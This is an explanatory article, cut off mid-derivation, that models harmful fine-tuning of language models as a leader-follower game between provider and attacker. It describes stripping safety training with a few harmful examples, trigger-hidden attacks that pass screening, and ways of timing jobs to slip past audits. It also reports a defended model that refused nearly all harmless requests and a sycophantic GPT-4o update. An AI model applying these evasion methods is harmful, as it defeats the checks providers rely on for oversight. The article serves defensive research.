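# Harmful fine-tuning as a leader-follower game between provider and attacker

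## What is harmful fine-tuning, and who moves first?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The provider trains the original model and then either publishes it or sells customers the chance to train it further. The attacker uses that access to get harmful help from the model. The provider has to choose its defence first, and the attacker can study the defence, or at least its effects, before deciding how to attack. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In such a game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then picks the reply that best serves its own goals, known as the best response.

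### Fine-tuning, safety training and refusal

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the desired answers. At each step, the training program computes the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A company might fine-tune a model to sort customer complaints or to write in a fixed format. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

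Providers also use fine-tuning to make models safe. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how this is usually done. The provider trains the pretrained model on a safety dataset that pairs harmful questions with safe answers, either directly or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human preferences between answers steer the training. Afterwards the model tends to refuse a request for malware. Because this learned behaviour depends on the same weights as everything else the model does, more training can undo it.

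Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) summarized an early and much-cited experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples removed its safeguards. The tuning cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's public service, and the model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but the result is still striking because Microsoft's guide to ordinary fine-tuning, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, warns customers that 10 examples are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably.

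The gap probably exists because the attacker has little to teach the model. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers struggle to remove it later (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Ordinary safety training leaves much of that knowledge in place and changes how the model responds to requests for it, so an attacker only has to change the response. Ordinary fine-tuning also does nothing to protect the refusals, since the loss measures only how well the model fits the new examples.

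Huang and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 2 7B, their own safety training, then fine-tuned it to judge the sentiment of film reviews, mixing in a growing share of harmful examples. As that share grew, the loss on the original safety examples rose, a sign that the model was losing its refusals. Training on harmful examples also lowered the loss on unseen harmful examples, so the effect spread beyond the requests in the training data. Accuracy on the film reviews barely changed, so a customer's usual quality check would not reveal the problem.

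Huang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on the safety examples before and after tuning, and found that the activations drifted further as the harmful share rose. They call this drift a plausible cause of the lost refusals. Drift and lost refusals did rise together, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, and the result comes from one small model that learned to refuse from only 1,000 safety examples.

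The experiment that Stanford HAI summarized found that even common, benign datasets weakened safety to some extent. Huang and colleagues found that tuning on film reviews alone hardly affected their model's safety, but they had chosen a low learning rate (the size of each weight change) partly because it preserved the model's refusals. Accidental damage therefore seems to depend on the data and the settings. Huang and colleagues consider unintentional harm more common than deliberate attacks, but the game concerns the deliberate attacker because a careless customer does not study the defence and plan around it.

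### Open weights

Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, distinguish this full access from access through a service that the provider controls. In both settings, they assume the attacker has too little computing power to train a comparable model from scratch. An attacker who could do so would not need the provider's model, so its built-in defences would not matter. The attack budget here covers data, training steps and computing power.

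With open weights, play runs as follows.

1. The provider fixes the weights and publishes them. Any protection that is to survive has to be in the weights by then.
2. The attacker sees the weights in full, and can read about the defence as well if the provider or its inventors have described it.
3. The attacker chooses everything about the later training: the data, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps. The attacker can also save versions along the way and keep the best one.
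4. The provider can do almost nothing. It can stop distributing the model or publish a safer successor, but it cannot recall the copies that people already hold.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further* that the provider acts only once, before release, while the attacker controls every later update. The provider cannot respond to a longer attack by training the defence for longer, because the defence is already final when the attacker chooses the attack's length.

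Safeguards outside the weights help little when users run the model themselves. A provider can publish a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers alongside the model, but these users can switch it off. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI examples. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

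### Fine-tuning services

With a fine-tuning service, customers upload data, and the provider runs the training and usually serves the resulting model from its own computers. In the game, the provider makes more moves than the attacker.

1. The provider fixes the safety-trained model and the rules of the service, including which settings customers may change, how it screens their data and how it tests the result.
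2. The attacker sees the service from outside: its documentation, its prices, whether a job goes through and how the tuned model answers. The weights stay hidden, and so may the details of the screening.
3. The attacker chooses the data to upload, including how much of it is harmful, along with any settings the service exposes.
4. The provider can still reject or filter the data, change how the training runs, test the tuned model before anyone uses it, monitor its use and shut it down.

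Researchers usually simplify the third step. Huang and colleagues, for example, assume that users control only the data, but real services give users somewhat more control. Google Cloud lets customers set the number of passes through the data, a multiplier on the learning rate and the size of the adapter (the small set of extra parameters that the job trains), according to *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Microsoft also lets them set how many examples go into each update. In Google's reinforcement learning service, customers supply prompts and a reward function that scores the model's answers, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, so an attacker can also choose what the training rewards. The provider still carries out every update and can refuse to do so.

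The provider still moves first even though it acts after the upload in the fourth step, because the game treats its strategy as a policy chosen in advance. If the provider has already decided to reject any file that scores above a certain level of harm, applying that rule later is not a new decision. Microsoft, for example, fails a training job when its screening finds harmful content above a set severity, and evaluates the tuned model for harmful responses before a customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes checks on all fine-tuned models.

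Such checks give the attacker a reason to hide the attack. An attacker with a private copy of open weights can train on openly harmful data because nobody inspects it. In a fine-tuning service, both the data and the tuned model have to pass the checks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes the difficult case, in which the dataset looks innocuous and the tuned model behaves well in tests, revealing dangerous abilities only when given a trigger that the attacker knows.

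At the end of 2026, OpenAI is winding down fine-tuning while Google is expanding it. OpenAI closed its service to new organizations in May and will stop accepting new jobs on January 6, 2027. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, when OpenAI retires those models. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and charges 1.5 times the base price to run a tuned model of the Gemini 3 generation or later. In mid-2026, Microsoft offered tuning of several OpenAI and open-weight models, while AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own models, Meta's Llama models and, from Anthropic, only Claude 3 Haiku, a March 2024 model.

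Some models appear in both settings. Microsoft and AWS both offer fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Screening by either company protects its own service, but an attacker with suitable hardware can download the same model and avoid the screening.

### What each side wants

The attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. Someone who wants working malware gains nothing from a model that complies but writes broken code. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a defence can succeed by preventing either compliance or capability. It can keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, which they call anchoring, or it can let harmful training proceed but make that training ruin the model's general ability, which they call self-destruction.

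That reasoning depends on the attacker's motive. Huang and colleagues describe another one, in which a user might tune a hosted model on harmful data to get harmful answers from the provider's own servers and expose the provider to legal liability. Such a user may care little about the quality of the answers. A self-destructing model would offer weaker protection in this case, though a model that produced only nonsense would still give the user little basis for a complaint.

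The provider also has more than one goal, because a model that refused everything would be safe and worthless. Rosati and colleagues turn the provider's side into four conditions:

- Resistance means that harmful training fails, or at least takes the attacker a long time.
- Stability means that the defended model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one.
- Generalization means that the defence also works against harmful examples that the provider did not have when building it.
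- Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes at about the usual speed.

Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune would still resist attack. A company that sells fine-tuning can hardly do the same, because its customers pay to train the model.

Resistance can be strong or weak. Let f(t) be the model's measured harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and let φ be the highest level the provider will accept. Strong resistance requires f(t) ≤ φ for every t, while weak resistance requires this only until the attacker's budget runs out. Weak resistance therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. A defence that holds for 1,000 steps is adequate against an attacker with a budget of 500 steps, but not against one with a budget of 5,000.

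### How researchers measure the outcome

The most common measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model fulfils. Researchers usually use an automatic classifier or another language model to judge whether the model has fulfilled a request. Huang and colleagues use a similar measure, the harmful score, which reflects how many of the model's answers a classifier labels harmful.

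Zloczower and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that are compliant, specific and convincing. Unlike a yes-or-no label, this score distinguishes a vague answer from a detailed one. An average score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model fulfilled 60% of the requests, and comparing it directly with an ASR from another paper would be a mistake.

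Capability, the model's performance on ordinary tasks, needs separate tests. Rosati and colleagues recommend standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. Research on fine-tuning services also measures fine-tune accuracy, which is performance on the task the customer wanted the model to learn. These scores can differ, since a model may sort film reviews perfectly after losing much of its general knowledge.

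Measurements of harm and capability are most informative when they come from the same checkpoint of the attacked model. A low attack success rate (ASR) might mean that the model still refuses or that it can no longer write coherent text, and the attacker fails in both cases. If harmfulness peaks at one checkpoint and capability collapses at another, reporting the worst figure for each combines results that no single checkpoint produced.

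### The question the game answers

These measures can rank defences only once someone has specified the attack. Many studies fix the harmful data and training settings and run the same attack against every defence. Suppose that in such a test, defence A holds the ASR to 5% and defence B holds it to 30%, with equal capability, so A looks better. Now suppose that an attacker who knows which defence is in place can change the training and reach 80% against A but only 35% against B, again with a fully capable model. A provider that expects this attacker should choose B.

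The leader-follower model makes that second comparison part of choosing a defence. For each possible defence, the provider works out the attacker's best response within the attack budget, then scores the result by the harm that follows and the burden the defence places on honest users. The provider then chooses the defence with the best score.

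## When does it help the provider to commit first?

Moving first helps the provider when a visible defence changes what the attacker decides to do. But if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed and the attacker sees the whole defence, the provider may do worse than if both sides chose at the same time.

Let x be the leader's strategy and y the follower's, with payoffs u_L(x, y) and u_F(x, y). The follower's best responses to x, written BR(x), are the strategies y that maximize u_F(x, y). Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the commitment must be absolute, so that the leader cannot back out later. The usual comparison is with a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution when both players choose simultaneously. In such an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

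### A game in which commitment pays

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used a small game in 2006 to show the value of commitment. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that the leader and follower choose simultaneously. Up gives the leader 1 more than Down in either column, so the leader plays Up. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left, and the leader gets 2.

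If the leader commits to Down, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 3. Conitzer points out that merely announcing Down would not achieve this, because the leader would gain by switching to Up at the last moment, and a follower who expected the switch would play Left.

The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. (A pure strategy involves no randomness.) Let p be the probability of Up. The follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right is a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. The leader's best mix follows from taking the follower's replies one at a time:

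- If the follower is to play Left, p must be at least 1/2. The leader then gets 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is at most 2.
- If the follower is to play Right, p must be at most 1/2. The leader then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is at most 3.5.

The leader therefore mixes evenly and gets 3.5. Conitzer explains that the same procedure works for any game that can be written as a table. It involves solving one linear program (an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) for each possible reply, which a computer can do quickly even for large tables.

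The payoffs can describe a fine-tuning service. The provider either skips an investigation (Up) or carries one out (Down), and the attacker either attacks (Left) or stays away (Right). An attack lowers the provider's payoff by 2 in either row, because the investigation comes too late to prevent the harm, and investigating lowers it by 1. If the provider decided case by case, it would never investigate, and the attacker would always attack. Committing to investigate half the time makes attacking no better than staying away, and requires half as many investigations as always investigating.

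### When the follower is indifferent

The figure of 3.5 assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. At p = 1/2, the follower's expected payoff is 1/2 from either column. The leader gets 3.5 if the follower plays Right, but only 1.5 if it plays Left.

When several replies are equally good for the follower, game theorists break the tie in one of two standard ways. Under the strong, or optimistic, convention, the follower chooses the reply that is best for the leader, and under the weak, or pessimistic, convention, it chooses the one that is worst for the leader. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026) briefly describes both. The leader chooses x to maximize the largest value of u_L(x, y) among the replies y in BR(x) under the strong convention, and the smallest value under the weak one.

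In the table game, the pessimistic problem has no exact solution. The leader gets 3.49 at p = 0.49 and 3.499 at p = 0.499, but its payoff drops to 1.5 at p = 0.5. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* that, in a game about placing sensors on a network, a best mixed strategy always exists under the strong convention but need not exist under the pessimistic one.

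How the follower breaks a tie rarely matters to a leader who can adjust the probabilities freely. In the table game, the leader can remove the tie by giving up 0.01, which gives the follower its own reason to play Right. Tie-breaking can matter when the leader has only a short list of pure options. A provider choosing between two finished models cannot publish one that is 1% closer to the other, so if the attacker is indifferent between a mild and a severe attack on the chosen model, the provider may be unable to break the tie. It is safer to assume the severe attack, since an indifferent attacker has no reason to choose the mild one.

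*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, uses the same game but gives the follower 2 instead of 1 in the bottom right cell. The follower then strictly prefers Right at an even mix, so the leader gets 3.5 without any assumption about ties. But 3.5 is no longer the leader's maximum, because the follower keeps playing Right until p reaches 2/3, where the leader gets about 3.67.

### Police patrols and other security games

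Pita and colleagues used the leader-follower model to schedule police work at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport police had too few officers to watch every road and terminal all the time, and anyone who observed a fixed schedule long enough could plan an attack around it. Their program, ARMOR, treats the police as the leader, computes the best mixed strategy and draws each schedule from it. The police began using it for vehicle checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols in November.

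If the police can staff two checkpoints, each of their pure strategies is a pair of roads. The attacker picks a road or decides not to attack. ARMOR assigns checkpoints to some roads more often than others, since an attack in one place could kill people while an attack in another would mostly cost money. Officers can override the schedule, and the program warns them if their changes make it too much less random. The deployment showed that a police force could work with such schedules, but attacks on any one airport are far too rare to show whether the schedules deterred anyone.

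In models of this type, called security games, a defender spreads a limited number of guards over several targets. Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts an attacker who strikes there. The approach is still common. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to anti-poaching patrols and infrastructure protection, and assumes that the attacker sees the defender's committed strategy. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) justifies having the defender move first on the grounds that defenders seldom change a defence once they have deployed it, which gives attackers time to study it. An open-weight release is an extreme case because the provider cannot change copies that attackers have already downloaded.

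Some attackers strike without watching the defender first, perhaps because the guards are in plain clothes or because watching costs too much. The defender may not know whether an attacker has watched, and the best strategy against one kind of attacker could be poor against the other. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines when the defender really has to choose between the two strategies.

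In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the best mixed strategy for the defender to commit to is the one with the best guaranteed payoff. This is also the defender's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, so it works whether or not the attacker is watching. Most security games are not zero-sum. For instance, the attacker's costs may matter a lot to the attacker and hardly at all to the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that a weaker result still holds if the attacker strikes only one target and if any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. Every optimal commitment is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can again use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The airport checkpoints meet the second condition because each guard covers a single place, but US air marshals do not because they have to fly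 complete tours.

In the random games that Korzhyk and colleagues generated, the optimal commitment was almost always a Nash strategy, even when guards had to cover targets in groups. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. In one of their examples, the defender has a single guard and the attacker can hit two of three targets. If the attacker strikes the most sensitive target, the defender loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded, so guarding it hardly limits the damage. If the attacker strikes either of the others, the defender loses 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded.

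If the attacker can see the probabilities, the defender should guard the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to make the attacker aim both strikes elsewhere. The defender's expected loss is then 5. If the attacker cannot see the probabilities, guarding the sensitive target does not deter the attacker. In equilibrium, the defender leaves that target unguarded, the attacker hits it every time, and the expected loss is 12.5. This two-strike case is relevant to fine-tuning services, where one attacker can submit many jobs.

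Under the strong convention, a leader that can commit to any mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its Nash strategy. A leader limited to pure strategies may do worse than in a Nash equilibrium.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, a fine-tuning service receives two types of job, A and B. In each round, its staff can deeply review only one type, which catches any attack of that type. The attacker gains 3 from a type A attack that gets through and 1 from a type B attack that gets through, and loses 1 if caught. The game is zero-sum, so the provider loses whatever the attacker gains and gains whatever the attacker loses.

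If the provider always reviews A, the attacker uses B and gets 1. If it always reviews B, the attacker uses A and gets 3. Suppose instead that the provider reviews A with probability a and B with probability 1 − a, and that the attacker knows a but not the result of each draw. The attacker then expects

- 3(1 − a) − a = 3 − 4a from an attack through A, and
- a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 from an attack through B.

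Raising a makes A worth less to the attacker and B worth more. The attacker chooses whichever is worth more, so the provider does best where they are equal, at a = 2/3. Both attacks are then worth 1/3, and any other mix gives the attacker more. The provider has to base the probabilities on what each attack is worth, because if it tossed a fair coin, the attacker would use A and expect 1, which is no better for the provider than always reviewing A.

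The attacker could also submit a job of each type in the same round. At a = 2/3, the two attacks together would be worth 2/3 to the attacker. The provider's best reply is to raise a to 3/4, which lowers the attacker's expected total to 1/2, all of it from the attack through B.

Suppose now that the attacker is back to one attack per round but may also stay away, for a payoff of 0. With one review per round, the attacker still attacks, because 1/3 is better than 0. To deter every attack, the provider would have to make both types unprofitable. An attack through A is unprofitable when 3 − 4a ≤ 0, so the provider must review A with probability at least 3/4. It must review B with probability at least 1/2. Together these require 1.25 reviews per round, and the provider has only one, so it can reduce the attacker's payoff but cannot deter the attacker.

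With extra staff, the provider could review both types in a quarter of the rounds, only A in half of them and only B in the remaining quarter. It could also try to raise the penalty. If an attacker gains g when an attack succeeds and loses k when it is caught, the provider needs a review probability of g/(g + k) to deter the attack. Raising k from 1 to 2 lowers this probability to 3/5 for A and 1/3 for B, which add up to 14/15, so one review per round would be enough. At these exact thresholds the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away, so a careful provider would review slightly more often.

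### Hidden and revealed draws

These results assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but not which type the provider will review this time. If the attacker learns this before choosing, it uses the other type. The table gives the attacker's expected payoff under four rules, with one attack per round.

| Provider's rule | Draw hidden | Draw revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Always review A | 1 | 1 |
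| Always review B | 3 | 3 |
| Review either with probability 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Review A with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

When the draw is revealed, the rule that is best for a hidden draw does worse than always reviewing A. In general, a leader whose draws are visible cannot do better than committing to its best pure strategy, because it receives an average of what its pure strategies would earn. Conitzer therefore distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from randomizing over which pure strategy to commit to. In the game with Up and Down, a visible coin toss would give the leader 2 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it could get by committing to Down.

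Lin and colleagues make the same comparison for intrusion detection. In their simplest example, two routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected intrusion is worth 3 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, while a detected one is worth −1 to the attacker and 1 to the defender. If the attacker sees where the sensor is, it takes the other route, and the defender gets −1. If the defender places the sensor by a hidden coin toss, the attacker tries both routes, one attempt fails, and the defender gets 0. The difference comes entirely from what the attacker can see.

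Hiding the draw can also make the attacker's planning harder. Lin and colleagues show that an attacker who sees the sensors can find the best route with a standard shortest-path calculation. When the draw is hidden, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A defender can't count on much protection from this, though, because an approximate method found a best response in 992 of 1,000 cases on networks small enough to check every possible attack.

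An open-weight release is a pure commitment. The provider could randomize beforehand, for example by training several defended versions and publishing one at random, but the attacker downloads the version that was chosen. Giving different versions to different people would not help much either, since each attacker could study their own copy. An attacker with the weights may not know at first how the provider trained the model, but can try one attack after another on a private copy, with no risk of getting caught, until one works.

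For such a provider, moving first can be a handicap. In the audit example, a provider restricted to one visible choice concedes 1, while simultaneous play would hold the attacker to 1/3. In the first game, by contrast, visibly committing to Down raised the leader's payoff from 2 to 3 because it led the follower to make a choice that suited both sides. A provider of open weights can benefit from moving first in the same way if its defence leads the attacker to give up or choose a less harmful attack. That is possible when attacking takes a lot of money or time, because the attacker loses what it spends but the provider does not gain an equal amount. If attacking takes little money or time and the two sides want exactly opposite things, the provider gains nothing from going first and can only publish the version whose worst case is least bad.

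A fine-tuning service can keep its draws secret because it conducts the reviews internally. They must stay secret until the attacker has chosen what to submit. If the service decided once a month which type to review, the first few results would reveal the choice, and the attacker could switch types for the rest of the month. Drawing again in every round prevents this. Delays can also reveal that a job is under review. If reviewed jobs take noticeably longer and customers can cancel them without penalty, an attacker can withdraw a job as soon as it seems to be under review.

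### How the attacker learns the odds

A commitment to a mixed strategy can influence the attacker only if the attacker knows the probabilities, but the provider makes its draws in secret. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, notes that a defender who acts every day can build a reputation for a particular mixed strategy. The power to commit then depends on what outsiders can observe. A service that handles jobs every day is well placed to build such a reputation, but only for behaviour that outsiders can see. Customers may notice rejected jobs, but they may be unable to tell whether an innocent job was reviewed thoroughly or not at all. A provider could therefore be tempted to save money on reviews, and attackers may suspect this.

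Even an honest provider has to account for attackers who have seen only a limited number of outcomes. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the ideal commitment can then turn out badly, as it does in the game with Up and Down. The leader's best mix makes the follower exactly indifferent between Left and Right. Suppose the follower watches an odd number of past draws and takes the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Half the time it will have seen more Up than Down, and it will play Left. The leader averages 2.5 overall, less than it would get by always playing Down.

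The leader can avoid most of this problem by choosing a mix further from the tipping point. If the leader plays Up with probability 0.4 and the follower has watched 25 draws, the follower will misjudge the mix about 15% of the time and the leader will average about 3.1. That is slightly more than the leader gets from pure commitment, and the margin grows as the follower sees more draws.

How much the attacker's beliefs about the odds of review matter to a provider depends on what its reviews are for. In the one-attack audit, reviewing A with probability 2/3 holds the attacker to 1/3 whichever type it uses, whatever the attacker believes about the odds. Deterrence does depend on those beliefs, because a provider could review enough jobs to make every attack unprofitable and still be attacked by people who think it hardly reviews any.

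## How is the game written as an optimization problem over model weights?

In the audit example, the provider chose between two types of job, so it could work out the attacker's best response to every possible mix. A provider that builds its defence into a model has to choose billions of weights, and the attacker's response is an entire training run. Researchers write this version of the game as a bilevel optimization problem, in which the provider solves an outer problem and the attacker solves another one nested inside it.

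### The provider's problem and the attacker's

Let θ be the weights that the provider releases, and let a be an attack on them. After the attack, the model has harmfulness H(θ, a), which could be its ASR, and capability U(θ, a). The symbol ∅ stands for no attack, so U(θ, ∅) is the capability of the model as released. The two problems are then:

- **Provider:** choose θ to minimize H(θ, a) for a in BR(θ), subject to U(θ, ∅) ≥ τ_P.
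- **Attacker:** BR(θ) contains the attacks a that maximize H(θ, a), subject to cost(a) ≤ B and U(θ, a) ≥ τ_A.

An attack a is a complete plan that specifies the data, the training method and the number of steps. B is the attack budget. The threshold τ_P is the lowest capability the provider will accept in the model it releases, and τ_A is the lowest the attacker will accept in the model it ends up with.

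An anchoring defence keeps H(θ, a) low, while a self-destructing defence pushes U(θ, a) below τ_A. A provider that sells fine-tuning must also add trainability as a constraint.

For a fine-tuning service, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) restricts the attacker's choice a to the uploaded dataset, including the share of it that is harmful. The provider does not know this share when it chooses θ. If the provider also filters uploads or tests tuned models, it chooses the rules for doing so along with θ in the outer problem.

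Published versions of the problem usually give the attacker less choice than this. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a defence called PATCHER, comes close to the form above. In its formulation, the provider minimizes the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning while keeping usefulness at or above a minimum score. The provider does not know the attacker's dataset, but the attacker uses one fixed training procedure and cannot choose another.

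*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) instead minimizes the average loss over a set of simulated attacks. The average can be low even when one attack often succeeds, and a real attacker would choose that attack. Suppose one defence holds the attack success rate to 0% against nine attacks but 90% against a tenth, while a second defence allows 20% against all ten. The averages are 9% and 20%, which favour the first defence, but an attacker who picks the best of the ten attacks succeeds 90% of the time against it and only 20% of the time against the second.

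A third approach replaces the training run with a limit on how far the weights can move. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who fine-tune dangerous knowledge back into models after developers have tried to remove it. The attacker can add any change δ of length at most ρ to the weights, and the provider prepares for the worst such change. However, ρ doesn't limit the attacker's budget, so someone who trains for longer may move the weights outside the region that the provider protected.

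### Why capability needs a floor

Without the constraint U(θ, ∅) ≥ τ_P, the provider's best choice is a useless model. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for conversations. In their game, an attacker sends a series of prompts, and the defender answers or refuses each one. The defender's payoff is −1 if the conversation as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's.

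La Malfa and colleagues assume that a conversation of only refusals is harmless, so a defender that always refuses gets 0 whatever the attacker does. No strategy can get more than 0, so refusing everything is optimal and forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker strategy. This defender also refuses every harmless request, but the game scores only malicious ones.

The proof does not carry over directly to harmful fine-tuning, because an attacker can train a model out of refusing everything, but the provider can get the same result by destroying the model. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a safeguard could resist tampering very well by overwriting the weights with noise. An attacker whose budget is too small to train a model from scratch gains nothing from the noise, so H is 0 for every attack within the budget and no other release can do better.

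La Malfa and colleagues propose requiring zero harm and then maximizing worst-case helpfulness. The provider's problem above constrains capability instead. This is probably more practical for open weights, because a provider may have no capable model that stays harmless under every attack within the attacker's budget.

A floor protects only the abilities that U measures. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested several defences against attacks that remove refusal without training. On Yi-1.5-9B, latent adversarial training, an older defence, cut the ASR from 84.9% to 0% and left the MMLU score unchanged at 71.3%. But the defended model complied with only 0.4% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, down from 98%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.92 to 1.00.

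A provider whose floor covered only MMLU would have accepted this model, even though it refused almost everything. Muhamed and colleagues tried only a few settings of the older defence on each model, so better settings might have avoided the collapse. Either way, U has to include both knowledge and compliance with harmless requests.

### Why nobody can solve the inner problem exactly

A computer can check every reply in a game written as a table, but it can't do that here because nobody can list every dataset, loss function and training schedule that an attacker might use. Even when all of these are fixed, finding the attacker's best reply is hard because the harmful loss depends on billions of weights and has many separate low points. Training finds one of these points but doesn't show that it is the lowest.

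An exact solution would also misrepresent real attackers, who stop after a limited amount of training. The provider's θ sets the starting weights, but the harmful loss depends only on the final ones. An attacker who could always find the lowest possible harmful loss would reach it from any starting weights, so every defence for a given type of model would be equally useless. The starting weights matter in practice because they affect how far an attacker gets before stopping.

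For this reason, defences replace the best response with a simulated attack. The provider copies its current weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for a fixed number of steps and looks at the result. Researchers call this unrolling the inner problem. Let z₀ = θ, and let L_h be the harmful loss, meaning the loss on harmful examples. Each simulated step is

z_{t+1} = z_t − η∇L_h(z_t),

where η is the learning rate and ∇L_h is the gradient, the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest. After T steps the attacked weights are z_T.

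The provider then scores the attacked model with a penalty R(z_T), which might be high when the model no longer refuses. Zloczower and colleagues write the usual training objective as an alignment loss on the released weights plus a multiple of this penalty. The alignment loss includes a capability term, which replaces the floor. A hard floor rules out any model below it, but the weighted sum allows a loss of capability if the penalty falls by enough.

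### The meta-gradient and its shortcut

To improve θ, the provider has to know how a small change in the weights before the attack would affect the penalty after it. The derivative that answers this is the meta-gradient. By the chain rule, it is

Jᵀ∇R(z_T),

where ∇R(z_T) shows how the attacked weights should change, and J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each attacked weight moves when each original weight moves. The superscript T in Jᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.

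The Jacobian for the whole attack is the product of T factors, one for each attack step. If the weights before a step shift slightly, the weights after it shift by the same amount, minus η times the resulting change in the gradient. That change depends on the curvature of the harmful loss, given by its Hessian matrix, ∇²L_h. Each step therefore multiplies a small shift by the factor I − η∇²L_h(z_t), where I is the identity matrix.

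For a model with 8 billion weights, the Jacobian has 64 billion billion entries, so nobody computes it directly. A program can instead get the meta-gradient by working backwards through the simulated attack one step at a time, without storing the Jacobian. But it has to keep or recompute the model's state at every step, so long attacks take a lot of memory and time. The provider also has to repeat this process for each of its own updates. With 1,000 updates and a 500-step attack before each one, it would run 500,000 attack steps.

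Tamirisa and colleagues note that differentiating through the attack may not be feasible. They instead write the attacked weights z_T as θ plus a displacement and treat the displacement as a constant when taking the derivative. This replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix, so the provider updates θ using only ∇R(z_T). The provider still has to simulate the attack but doesn't have to backpropagate through it.

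The idea comes from meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. A provider instead wants starting weights from which a model learns harmful tasks slowly or not at all. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar simplification for two networks that learn side by side. The follower learns faster, so it stays close to its best response, and the leader treats the follower's latest state as fixed. A provider cannot save work in quite that way. A real attacker will start from the provider's final weights, so the simulated attacker has to keep restarting from the provider's current weights.

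### A model with one parameter

A model with a single weight θ shows what the shortcut leaves out. Let its capability loss be θ²/2, so the model is most capable at θ = 0. Let the harmful loss be (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1, and let the learning rate be 0.1. Each attack step moves θ a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. The attack succeeds if θ ends up above 0.2.

After T steps from a start of θ₀, the weight is

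θ_T = 1 − 0.9^T × (1 − θ₀).

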